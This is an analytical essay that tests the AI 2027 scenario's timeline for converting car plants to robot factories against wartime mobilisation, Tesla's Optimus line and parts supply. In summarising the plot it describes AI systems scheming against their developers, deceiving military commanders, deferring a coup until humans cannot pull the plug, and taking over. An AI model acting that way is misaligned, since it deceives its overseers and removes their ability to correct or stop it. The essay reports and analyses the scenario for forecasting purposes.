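# Does AI 2027 overstate the speed of industrial and military buildout, and how should compressed scenarios be judged?

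## What AI 2027 says will be built, and when

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story that its writers offer as one likely path rather than a full probability distribution. It opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and ends in the 2030s, after AI has either wiped out humanity or helped it settle the solar system. In between, it describes a buildout, the physical making and installing of factories, robots, power supply and weapons, most of which happens within about two years. We know roughly how long it took to build factories and armies in the past, so we can compare this part of the story with the historical record in a way that we can't for the parts about machine minds.

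Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. The project's *About Us* credits the content to the other four and says that Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. Lifland recalled in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that drafting began in early 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team wrote one period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, repeating the process many times.

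The AI Futures Project trusted the early chapters of AI 2027 more than the late ones. It starts its tabletop exercises, role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI, in April 2027 of the story, because that is the last moment that feels to its staff "anywhere close to a robust prediction". All the robot factories in the scenario come after April 2027.

AI 2027 has two endings, which share the same story up to October 2027. By then OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated its own AI research, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, partly because of a stolen model. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity dies. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow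 down and reassess. The company then switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in charge, though a small group holds the real power. The authors wrote the race ending first, which they found more plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show how the same premises might lead to a better outcome.

The physical claims of Kokotajlo and colleagues line up like this:

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
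|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally | OpenBrain works with a weaker, more transparent model |
| February 2028 | | The US and China announce special economic zones; conversion of car factories starts |
| April–May 2028 | | Superintelligence arrives; the zones are running |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field | Projected output: a million units a month |
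| 2028, no month given | The US and China create special economic zones | |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month | |
| 2029 | New weapons on both sides, then a deal to end the arms buildup | Robots are commonplace |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded; new ones open around the world | |
| Early 2030 | Old zones, new zones and "large parts of the ocean" are full | |
| Mid-2030 | Human extinction | |
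| Around 2030 | | Rockets launch and people begin to settle the solar system |

### How the building goes

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 first gains power in offices and politics. It then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones (SEZs), where they waive ordinary regulation and let AI plan the factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Human workers, many of whom lost their jobs to AI, do the early construction, and Agent-5 guides them through every step by smartphone and augmented-reality glasses.

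Some of the new factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most make the means to build more factories. This is the start of what AI 2027 calls a robot economy, in which AI runs factories, mines, power plants and robots that make more of themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double in size in about a year if they relied only on their own output, and faster in practice because they can buy from the ordinary economy around them.

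In AI 2027, the weapons of 2029 include insect-sized drones to attack infantry, bird-sized drones to hunt them, new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The two governments then agree to stop arming and to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The agreement doesn't slow the factories, and by early 2030 the only room left is in the areas where humans live. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into those areas and builds there for about three months before humans go extinct.

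That last date has the least support of any in the sequence. Lifland told AXRP that the team did not feel strongly about the gap of two years or so between superintelligence and takeover, and added, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." The figure of a million robots a month has more support, including an appendix on how fast such an economy could double.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI research slows for a few months, but robot production is projected to reach a million a month half a year sooner than in the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues also show more of their reasoning here. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so someone who bought a tenth of the car plants and converted them "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month". OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins to do this in February 2028. The scenario then projects a million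 robots a month by mid-year, on the ground that superintelligent managers could direct the whole conversion. Later chapters describe busy factories and exponential growth but never mention the million again, so in this ending it remains a projection.

*AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that assembly lines have never changed over that fast. It is therefore, by its own account, a compressed scenario, one that fits production, construction or deployment into much less time than such work has usually taken. The footnote attributes the speed to almost a million superintelligences, which is slightly at odds with the plot. The model in use in February 2028 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but the scenario doesn't announce superintelligence until the April chapter.

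### Reading the numbers

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Lifland told AXRP that "far" means the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median one. If the median person scores 50 on an open-ended test and the best person scores 80, an AI would need 140 to count as superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, while Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, puts it in early 2028. A difference of a few months matters much more for the building programme, which has to reach a million robots a month by December 2028, than for the AI forecast.

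Every factory also has a lead time, the delay between deciding to build something and its first useful output. If a company orders a robot plant in January and the first robot leaves it in October, the lead time is nine months, and spending more on robots in the spring won't shorten it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* treats lead time as an early limit on the whole industry, whose output "cannot grow much above current trends until new factories come online". The slowdown ending leaves four or five months for both the lead time and the climb to full output. The race ending gives no founding month for its zones, so the time it leaves is unclear. The chapter that introduces them opens in mid-2028, which suggests about six months, but a start at the beginning of the year would allow twelve.

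A million robots a month is a production rate, equivalent to twelve million a year, but far fewer than twelve million would exist when the factories first reached it. If monthly output rose in even steps from zero in July 2028 to a million in December, the factories would have built three million robots by the end of the year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are also ambiguous about who makes the million robots a month. They write that both America and China create the zones, turn to Agent-5 and its building sites, and then write that by December "they are producing a million new robots per month". "They" could mean the two countries together, each country separately, or only the American zones. The AI Futures Project's summary mentions only the United States as rapidly industrialising, which favours the American reading, though such a brief text might have left out China anyway. If the figure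 is a joint total split evenly, each country makes 500,000 robots a month, which halves the American output to be compared with American car production.

AI 2027 uses the word "robot" broadly. In the slowdown ending, the million robots include general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. A later footnote adds that many of the new robots cannot move about and are machine tools or other factory and laboratory equipment. A car plant would have to change far less to make driverless vans than to make humanoids, so the difficulty of reaching a million depends heavily on the mix, which AI 2027 does not specify. The race ending does not define the term, but the broad sense probably applies there too. Comparing the million with today's output of humanoids alone tests a harder claim than the one AI 2027 makes.

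The last measure is doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Epoch AI puts the present average for robot production at about three years, with wide variation between types. At that pace, an industry that makes 12 million robots a year would make 24 million a year three years later. If it doubled every year, as the zones do even without outside trade, it would make 96 million. Most of what happens in the story after 2028, including the crowded zones and the factories on the ocean, depends on this yearly doubling rather than on the first million robots.

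### Three separate questions

None of the events in the table has fallen due yet, as of December 2026, but the authors have already pushed back their expectations of when superintelligence will arrive. Even at publication, 2027 was only their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note added to the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, predicted the full automation of coding some three to five years later than its predecessor had. In their follow-up scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it, and Lifland gave AXRP a personal median of about 2036. These forecasts concern AI research, so a later date for superintelligence would delay the start of factory construction without implying anything about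 how quickly the factories would then go up.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates the speed of AI progress from the question of whether factories and weapons could follow as quickly. Some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, hold back AI itself. Others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, limit what AI can do to the economy. In the scenario, AI gets past the first kind almost entirely inside data centres and meets the second kind only once it is already superintelligent. Alexander accepts the first half of this but is "skeptical" of such fast automation, though he defers to co-authors who had studied it more closely.

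A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects a slower buildout than AI 2027 does, with 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. The speaker compares this to Waymo, which has working self-driving cars but still needs years to put them into most taxi fleets. The gap between this forecast and AI 2027's depends more on how fast production grows than on the first year's output. At a steady million a month, making 100 million robots would take more than eight years, not far short of the speaker's range. If output started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take a little under three.

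On AI 2027's account, slower factory construction would postpone human extinction but change little else. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point in the scenario, the special economic zones do not exist and nobody has built any of the new robots. Lifland likewise told AXRP that the point of no return came around the end of 2027, and that the AI then waits mainly to be sure it can sustain itself without people.

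In AI 2027, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup in December 2027 because humans "could still likely 'pull the plug' if they tried to", and a footnote mentions that humans still lead in physical capabilities. The robots remove that lead. People have about two years in which they could act, but they don't because nothing has visibly gone wrong. If the buildout took ten years, they would have to remain inactive for all ten for the story to end the same way.

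## Converting car factories into robot factories

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the figure of a million robots a month is based on a short calculation about car plants. Kokotajlo and colleagues start with the million cars America builds each month, assume OpenBrain buys and converts a tenth of the plants to make 100,000 robots a month, and project ten times that output by mid-2028.

The first figure is slightly high, since American plants built between ten and eleven million vehicles a year in the mid-2020s, or nearer 900,000 a month, but the difference barely affects the argument. The purchase is also easy to accept if OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a fraction of one per cent of its shares would pay for the factories, whose owners would be keen to join because they expect huge profits. One per cent of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Tesla, which is building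 cars, batteries and robots, expects to spend about $20 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The calculation assumes, without giving a reason, that a factory can make one robot for each car it used to make. It then multiplies the result by ten without having OpenBrain buy ten times as many factories. The comparison with car production therefore supports only 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain could make the other 900,000 by converting every car plant in the country, getting ten robots out of the capacity that used to make one car, or building new plants, but the scenario doesn't specify which. Its footnote about superintelligent managers explains why the work might go quickly, but not where the extra capacity comes from.

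### How many robots replace one car

Judged by weight, a car plant could make many robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that a car weighs 1,500 kg, a humanoid robot weighs 80 kg, and half of the car industry's capacity would remain after the switch to robots. A car weighs as much as nearly 19 robots, so after the halving, about nine robots could be made in place of each car. Elsewhere in the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues put Tesla's Shanghai models at about two tonnes each, which is the weight of 25 robots, or about 12 after the same halving. On these figures, a tenth of America's car plants could make roughly a million robots a month, and the tenfold jump would need no extra factories.

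An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Epoch AI used RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility makes humanoids. Agility's target for the plant is 10,000 robots a year. Epoch assumed that 60% of this was realistic, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so a robot needs about as much factory space as a car. A tenth of the car plants would therefore make 90,000 robots a month, close to the scenario's 100,000. To make a million humanoids a month, OpenBrain would need every car plant in the country and about 10% more space.

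Even this lower figure is based on a production target rather than actual output. Epoch AI puts RoboFab's current output at only 150 to 500 robots a year, or 0.002 to 0.007 per square foot. It would be unfair to hold AI 2027 to that density, because RoboFab has barely started production and a busy plant could make far more. But nobody has yet run a humanoid factory with anything close to a car plant's output per square foot.

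Tesla's plans provide a third estimate. In 2026 the company removed the Model S and Model X lines from its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus, its humanoid robot. It designed the first Optimus line to make a million robots a year, as 易 reports. According to the production figures in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company made about 50,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the year to March 2026, including some Cybertrucks built in Texas. Tesla therefore plans to make at least 20 robots for every car the old lines were making. Those lines were running well below their capacity, which Tesla used to list as 100,000 cars a year, so comparing capacities gives a fairer ratio of about ten to one.

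| Basis | Robots per car | Monthly output from a tenth of US car plants | Share of US car plants needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space, RoboFab's discounted target | 0.9 | 90,000 | 111% |
| AI 2027's own assumption | 1 | 100,000 | 100% |
| Weight, 1,500 kg car, half of capacity lost | 9.4 | 940,000 | 11% |
| Weight, two-tonne car, half of capacity lost | 12.5 | 1.25 million | 8% |
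| Fremont target against the old lines' capacity | 10 | 1 million | 10% |
| Weight, two-tonne car, nothing lost | 25 | 2.5 million | 4% |

The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of ten or more, which is as large as the jump AI 2027 does not explain.

Comparing robots and cars by weight probably overestimates how many robots a car factory could build. Weight is a reasonable measure for a steel mill, where work grows with tonnage, but an assembly plant fits parts together, and a small machine can have many parts. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *马斯克发布大合照：特斯拉弗里蒙特工厂Optimus产线或已就绪！* (2026). If 19 robots took as much assembly work as one car, the car should have roughly 190,000 unique parts, several times more than any car has. However, Tesla's planners were working with an actual factory and still set a target of around ten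 robots per car. They may be wrong, but their target suggests that higher ratios remain plausible. The scenario's one-for-one swap is at the cautious end of the range, and a million robots a month is at least arithmetically possible without converting the whole industry.

### A billion robots a year

Todd applies the weight method to world car production. About 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. Dividing by 80 kg per robot gives 1.7 billion robots, and halving that leaves around 840 million, which Todd rounds to a billion a year, reached "perhaps in under five years". If we use Epoch's floor-space figures instead, the same factories would make about 80 million a year.

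The speed in this estimate comes almost entirely from converting existing plants. Todd points out that Tesla at least doubled its car production in many years, and that an industry growing at that pace would still need 17 years to get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. The estimate also assumes that robots can do most physical jobs as well as people, so demand is close to unlimited. Todd presents it as an order-of-magnitude calculation and asks readers who know about manufacturing to improve it.

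Several commenters challenged the estimate. One objection was that people would still want cars, so not every plant would convert. Todd replied that converting half of them would still give half a billion robots, which is fair, since the estimate was never meant to be accurate to a factor of two. A more serious objection was that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car and needs more machine time to make. Todd accepted a further twofold reduction for this, but noted that lighter parts can be easier to work with. I don't think a factor of two settles the question, because the estimates based on weight and floor space differ by a factor of about ten.

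Another commenter suggested that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. If so, the factories could be ready years before the mines. This objection is much weaker against AI 2027, whose 12 million robots a year would need about an eightieth as much lithium.

The last objection concerned maintenance. An average American car covers about 45,000 miles in three years, but a car that ran for 20 hours a day would cover about a million in the same time and wear out a couple of engines and several transmissions. A robot working around the clock might need repairs on a similar scale. Todd had allowed a third of the purchase price per year for maintenance, but the commenter thought it could be more like 220%. Factories would still produce as many robots, but a growing share of the industry's output would have to be spare parts, and a million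 new robots a month would add fewer than a million working robots to the fleet.

Conversion also has advantages. Cars and humanoids both use batteries, electric motors, electronics and sensors, and neither needs the clean rooms of a chip factory. Making robots doesn't require some of the most expensive equipment in a car plant, such as the giant presses that cast large sections of a car's body. A converted plant already has its power supply, loading docks and trained workforce. It lacks the machinery for making and fitting the new parts, and installing that machinery is most of the work.

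### What happened in the Second World War

Kokotajlo and colleagues take the wartime conversion of American industry as their model. Car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and the government redirected raw materials and transport to match. They imagine "something similar, except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process".

American car companies built enormous numbers of weapons, but the two most famous plants, Chrysler's tank plant and Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, were new factories on open land near Detroit, not converted car factories. Chrysler got its order in August 1940 and broke ground in September. It delivered its first tank in April 1941, eight months after the order, and began regular production that summer. Output peaked at about 900 tanks a month in December 1942, 28 months after the order.

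Ford had a harder time than Chrysler. It started building Willow Run in the spring of 1941 to make the B-24, a heavy bomber that another company had designed. The first bomber built entirely by Ford didn't appear until the autumn of 1942, and the plant finished only a few dozen by the end of that year. In 1944, about three years after construction began, it got close to its goal of one bomber an hour. Ford was trying to mass-produce a complicated aircraft whose design kept changing, while Chrysler was making a heavy vehicle, closer to what it already knew. A humanoid robot has more in common with an electric car than a bomber had with a Ford saloon, but it is still a new product with an unsettled design.

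Car companies converted their existing plants after February 1942, when the government stopped civilian car production. They cleared the plants and refitted them to make engines, guns, army trucks and aircraft parts. They had already been taking military orders for well over a year, so they weren't starting from scratch.

The United States built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939, 13,000 in 1940, 26,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output roughly doubled every year for four years and then levelled off. These counts understate the growth somewhat because heavy bombers made up more of the later output, but no year came close to a tenfold rise.

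Epoch AI compared yearly growth before and after mobilisation for several products. The last column below shows how long a tenfold increase would take at the post-mobilisation rates.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time to grow tenfold at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25x | 2.8x | 27 months |
| US tanks | 2.57x | 4.47x | 18 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 1.91x | 43 months |
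| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 18 months |

The fastest wartime expansions therefore took a year and a half to achieve the growth that AI 2027 depicts in four or five months. An industry that kept up the scenario's pace for a year would multiply its output at least 250 times. Synthetic rubber grew fastest in the table, but it started from almost nothing, and Epoch AI notes that the industry still took four years to build with enormous government funding.

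These cases could understate or overstate how quickly robot production could grow. Epoch notes that demand for machines that can replace human labour might be much greater than demand for any weapon, and would attract more money and effort. But a wartime government could order a whole industry to change what it made. AI 2027 gives its factories both advantages, since Wall Street invests trillions of dollars and the special economic zones waive the usual rules. I would treat the tank and fighter figures as a fair estimate of what people could do with robots if they tried as hard as they did in 1942. A tenfold rise in 18 to 27 months is already very fast by peacetime standards.

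### How long a factory takes now

Modern construction records support AI 2027's timeline better, at least for producing the first robot. Epoch AI reports that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Other new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, though 6 to 9 is possible when cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

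This is why the scenario's choice to convert factories rather than build new ones matters so much in the United States. Epoch estimates that an American company could completely refit a car assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. Its example is Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which Epoch says switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Louisville is a helpful comparison for the building work but a weaker one for the production that follows, because Ford was replacing one kind of car with another. Buying old factories offers much less benefit in China, where building a new one can take about as long as a refit.

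Finding enough workers looks manageable. Epoch AI calculates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Scaled up to AI 2027's 12 million humanoids a year, that becomes about 24 plants, just under 50,000 builders and at most about 145,000 operators. The American car industry already employs more people than that, and in the scenario AI has put many others out of work.

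All of these construction times end when a plant starts up, well before it reaches full output. When Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production, it was making some cars, but not yet the hundreds of thousands a year it makes today.

### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla's Fremont factory is the closest test of the scenario's plan so far, because Tesla has replaced car lines there with a humanoid robot line. In late January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the end of Model S and Model X production, and the last ones left the line in early May, as 财联社 reports. Tesla gave up little output, since models other than the 3 and Y made up only about 3% of the vehicles it produced the previous year. By contrast, a buyer of a tenth of all American car plants would have to shut down some busy lines.

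In April Musk promised that robot production would begin in late July or August, according to *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot* (2026) by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. He warned that early output would be "quite slow". Workers dismantled the old lines in 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). The new equipment included a production line from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators (the motorised joints that move a robot), batteries and other components. In its July report to investors, Tesla still listed the Optimus plant as under construction and said it expected to start production "soon".

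By late September Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, as Lambert reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). On 21 October Tesla announced the start of production and its first robots of mass-production quality. We can't date the first robot exactly, but Tesla went from its last Model S or X to a working robot line in less than five months, and missed Musk's date by a few weeks at most.

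Tesla's Fremont refit was faster than Epoch's range for an American refit, and Tesla did it without superintelligent managers. It took about as long as AI 2027 allows in the slowdown ending. If the scenario had claimed only that OpenBrain could turn some car plants into working robot plants between February and mid-2028, Fremont would be strong evidence for it.

But AI 2027 also predicts high production volume, and Fremont gives much less support to that claim. Musk's target is 20,000 robots a week, or about 87,000 a month, which would bring the line up to its design capacity. In October he said this was at least a year away, according to 易. Several hundred a week is only a few per cent of the target, and Tesla's October report gave no production figure. By early December Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could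 Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If he is right, the line will have taken 17 to 20 months to go from its last car to large-scale robot production, including less than five months for the refit.

Musk's record suggests that even this may be optimistic. In April 2024 he said that Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that other companies would get theirs in 2025. By July he had postponed useful work inside Tesla to 2025 and large-scale production for other companies to 2026 (Morris, 2024). According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, he promised 10,000 robots for 2025 in January of that year, then admitted a year later that none were doing useful work. Tesla now expects to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*,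 2026).

I wouldn't count most of these delays against AI 2027. Tesla was late mainly because it hadn't finished designing a robot that worked. The robot's hands wore out, and its software couldn't cope with unfamiliar tasks. In the scenario, AI designs the robots at superhuman speed, and OpenBrain converts the factories to make a robot that already works. AI 2027 also assumes that by 2027 Tesla and other companies have built large fleets of robots, which supply data for the new designs. Tesla may only just manage that by the end of the year.

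The slow climb in output is more relevant, because a good design wouldn't remove all of its causes. Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up, "because everything on the robot is new", according to a transcript from AllMind. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. For Optimus, it had to create the supply chain or make the parts itself. A car plant converted to make robots therefore keeps its building and workers but can't use most of its existing suppliers.

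### From one plant to a million a month

We can now roughly date the whole buildout, assuming that people run it. Suppose first that OpenBrain converts a tenth of the car plants, makes 100,000 robots a month as soon as they reopen, and then expands at the pace of American tank or fighter production. The refit would take 6 to 10 months and the tenfold expansion another 18 to 27. If the refit started in February 2028, OpenBrain would reach a million robots a month between early 2030 and early 2031.

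OpenBrain could move faster by converting plants in parallel instead of finishing one group before starting the next. A dozen lines with Fremont's planned capacity would make just over a million robots a month, and with enough money OpenBrain could start work on all twelve at once. If each took the 17 to 20 months that Musk now expects for Fremont, production would reach that rate between July and October 2029. This is the most favourable case I can construct from the record without assuming help from superintelligence, and it is a little over a year later than the date in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

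To get from there to mid-2028, AI would have to make the whole process about 3.5 to 5 times faster. The race ending allows between six months and a year, so it requires a speed-up of only about 1.4 to 3.3 times. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent management makes conversion about five times faster, so their dates follow from their assumption.

Twelve plants converting at once would all need the same new parts. According to Lambert, suppliers were already failing to keep up with one line at Fremont that made several hundred robots a week.

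## Robot parts and present output

Whether a shortage of parts would hold back AI 2027's factories depends on what counts as a robot. Epoch AI estimated world output of five kinds of machine in 2025 and how fast output of each kind had grown since 2022. The monthly figures below are the yearly estimates divided by twelve.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
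| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 47,500 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 2.75 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |

Together these come to almost 50 million machines a year, or just over four million a month. By this widest definition, the world already makes robots four times as fast as AI 2027's special economic zones do at the end of 2028. But most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which even AI 2027's broad definition excludes. Arms, quadrupeds and humanoids are a closer match. The world made about 56,000 of those a month in 2025, so a million a month would be an 18-fold increase.

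The scenario's bold claim is about machines that can do general factory work, such as fitting a cable, picking up a tool and moving on to the next job. It could reach its million more easily if most of the machines were driverless vans and fixed machine tools, but those wouldn't replace the human builders and factory workers on whom the AI depends, as the scenario requires.

These machines don't need legs. The G2, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot that inspects tablet computers at a factory in Nanchang, moves on wheels. Market researchers count humanoids more often than other general-purpose robots, and their counts include some wheeled models.

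### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Epoch AI doesn't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Quadrupeds have a steadier market in inspection and security, so Epoch considers their ten-month doubling time more reliable. However, Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, estimated that nearly 53,000 humanoids and quadrupeds shipped in 2025, 69% of them quadrupeds. That is about 37,000 quadrupeds, less than half of Epoch's figure, although their humanoid counts agree.

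Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 are fairly close to one another. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch's number. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary much more:

- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).
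- Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.
- IDC, another research firm, counted almost 25,000, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).
- A second Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 in China, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids between July and September, bringing the total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than 38,000, according to later Counterpoint figures reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The industry shipped as many humanoids in those three months as in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be around 54,000, or 3.4 times the previous year's. That is a doubling time of about seven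 months, only slightly longer than in Epoch's trend.

The third-quarter pace equals 64,000 humanoids a year, or 5,300 a month. AI 2027's million robots a month is nearly 190 times that, if all of them are humanoids. The gap is larger for robots that work in industry. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data, and about 19% to customer service. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots in six months.

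Industrial demand may now be growing faster. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, increased its share of shipments from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. Counterpoint's totals imply that it shipped about 1,000 robots in the first six months and 3,200 in the next three. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped slightly fewer robots in the third quarter than its quarterly average for the first half. A few large orders could explain one quarter's rise, but UBTECH's share is the best sign so far of a shift from shows to factories.

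Nearly all of this growth is in China. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Tesla and Figure AI, both American, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, Fortune reported. Tesla has since increased production about tenfold within a few months, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Shipment counts probably miss most of these robots because Tesla hasn't delivered any to customers, but including them at several hundred a week would add only a few thousand a quarter. If AI 2027's million refers to the American zones alone, those zones start with an industry far smaller than the world's.

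### Why gears are the scarcest part

Electric motors can be small and light if they spin fast, but they then produce little torque, or turning force. A knee or shoulder has to move slowly and lift a heavy limb. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that exchanges speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly a hundred times the torque.

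The gears must also fit together almost perfectly. A tenth of a degree of looseness at the shoulder would shift a hand 70 cm away by more than a millimetre, enough to miss a socket. Manufacturers therefore make precision reducers to tolerances of micrometres. A humanoid has these reducers at its hips, knees, ankles, shoulders, elbows and wrists. Several of these joints move in more than one direction and need a motor and reducer for each direction, so a whole robot uses 20 to 40 reducers.

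Epoch AI based its calculation on a fairly cheap humanoid without very dexterous hands. It has six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. Epoch's totals imply another twelve strain wave reducers, compact gears for tight spaces such as wrists. The world makes about three million planetary, two million cycloidal and twelve million strain wave reducers a year. That is enough strain wave reducers for a million humanoids, but each robot needs all three types, and the supplies of planetary and cycloidal reducers each limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

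That is 30 times the output of 2025 but only eight times the pace of late 2026. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months and the supply of reducers didn't grow, the industry would hit the limit in early 2028, just as OpenBrain starts converting car plants in AI 2027's slowdown ending. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assigns every reducer to humanoids and leaves none for industrial arms or anything else.

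Factory plans already exceed this supply. Tesla's first Optimus line alone is meant to make twice as many robots a year as the world's supply of reducers would allow, and the company is building another in Texas with a long-term target of ten million, 易 reports. Tesla makes actuators at Fremont, so it doesn't depend entirely on the existing market. But Musk acknowledged in October that output would depend on the weakest part of the supply chain.

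Reducer production can grow quickly by industrial standards. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily, accepting low margins and working closely with the companies that assemble the robots. Epoch AI considers a doubling by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 reasonable minimums. If demand suddenly surged, it thinks output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Twelve million would take 24 times the present supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers, which is within that range, but AI 2027 requires the parts in 2028.

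Better hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch reports that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other companies followed Tesla. If it tripled, the present supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. This figure is rough, since fingers use much smaller gears than knees and might need new production lines anyway. A robot on wheels with simple grippers would need fewer reducers, because it would have no leg joints, which use many of the planetary reducers.

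### The other parts

Several other parts would run short if the industry tried to make millions of humanoids a year. Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, torque sensors measure the force on a joint, and encoders measure its angle. The middle column below gives Epoch AI's estimate of how many humanoids could be built from the world's present supply of each part if no other industry used any. The last column shows how much that supply would have to grow for the industry to make 12 million humanoids a year.

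| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24x |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12x |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 10x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 10x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8x |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 5x |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 5x |
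| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3x |
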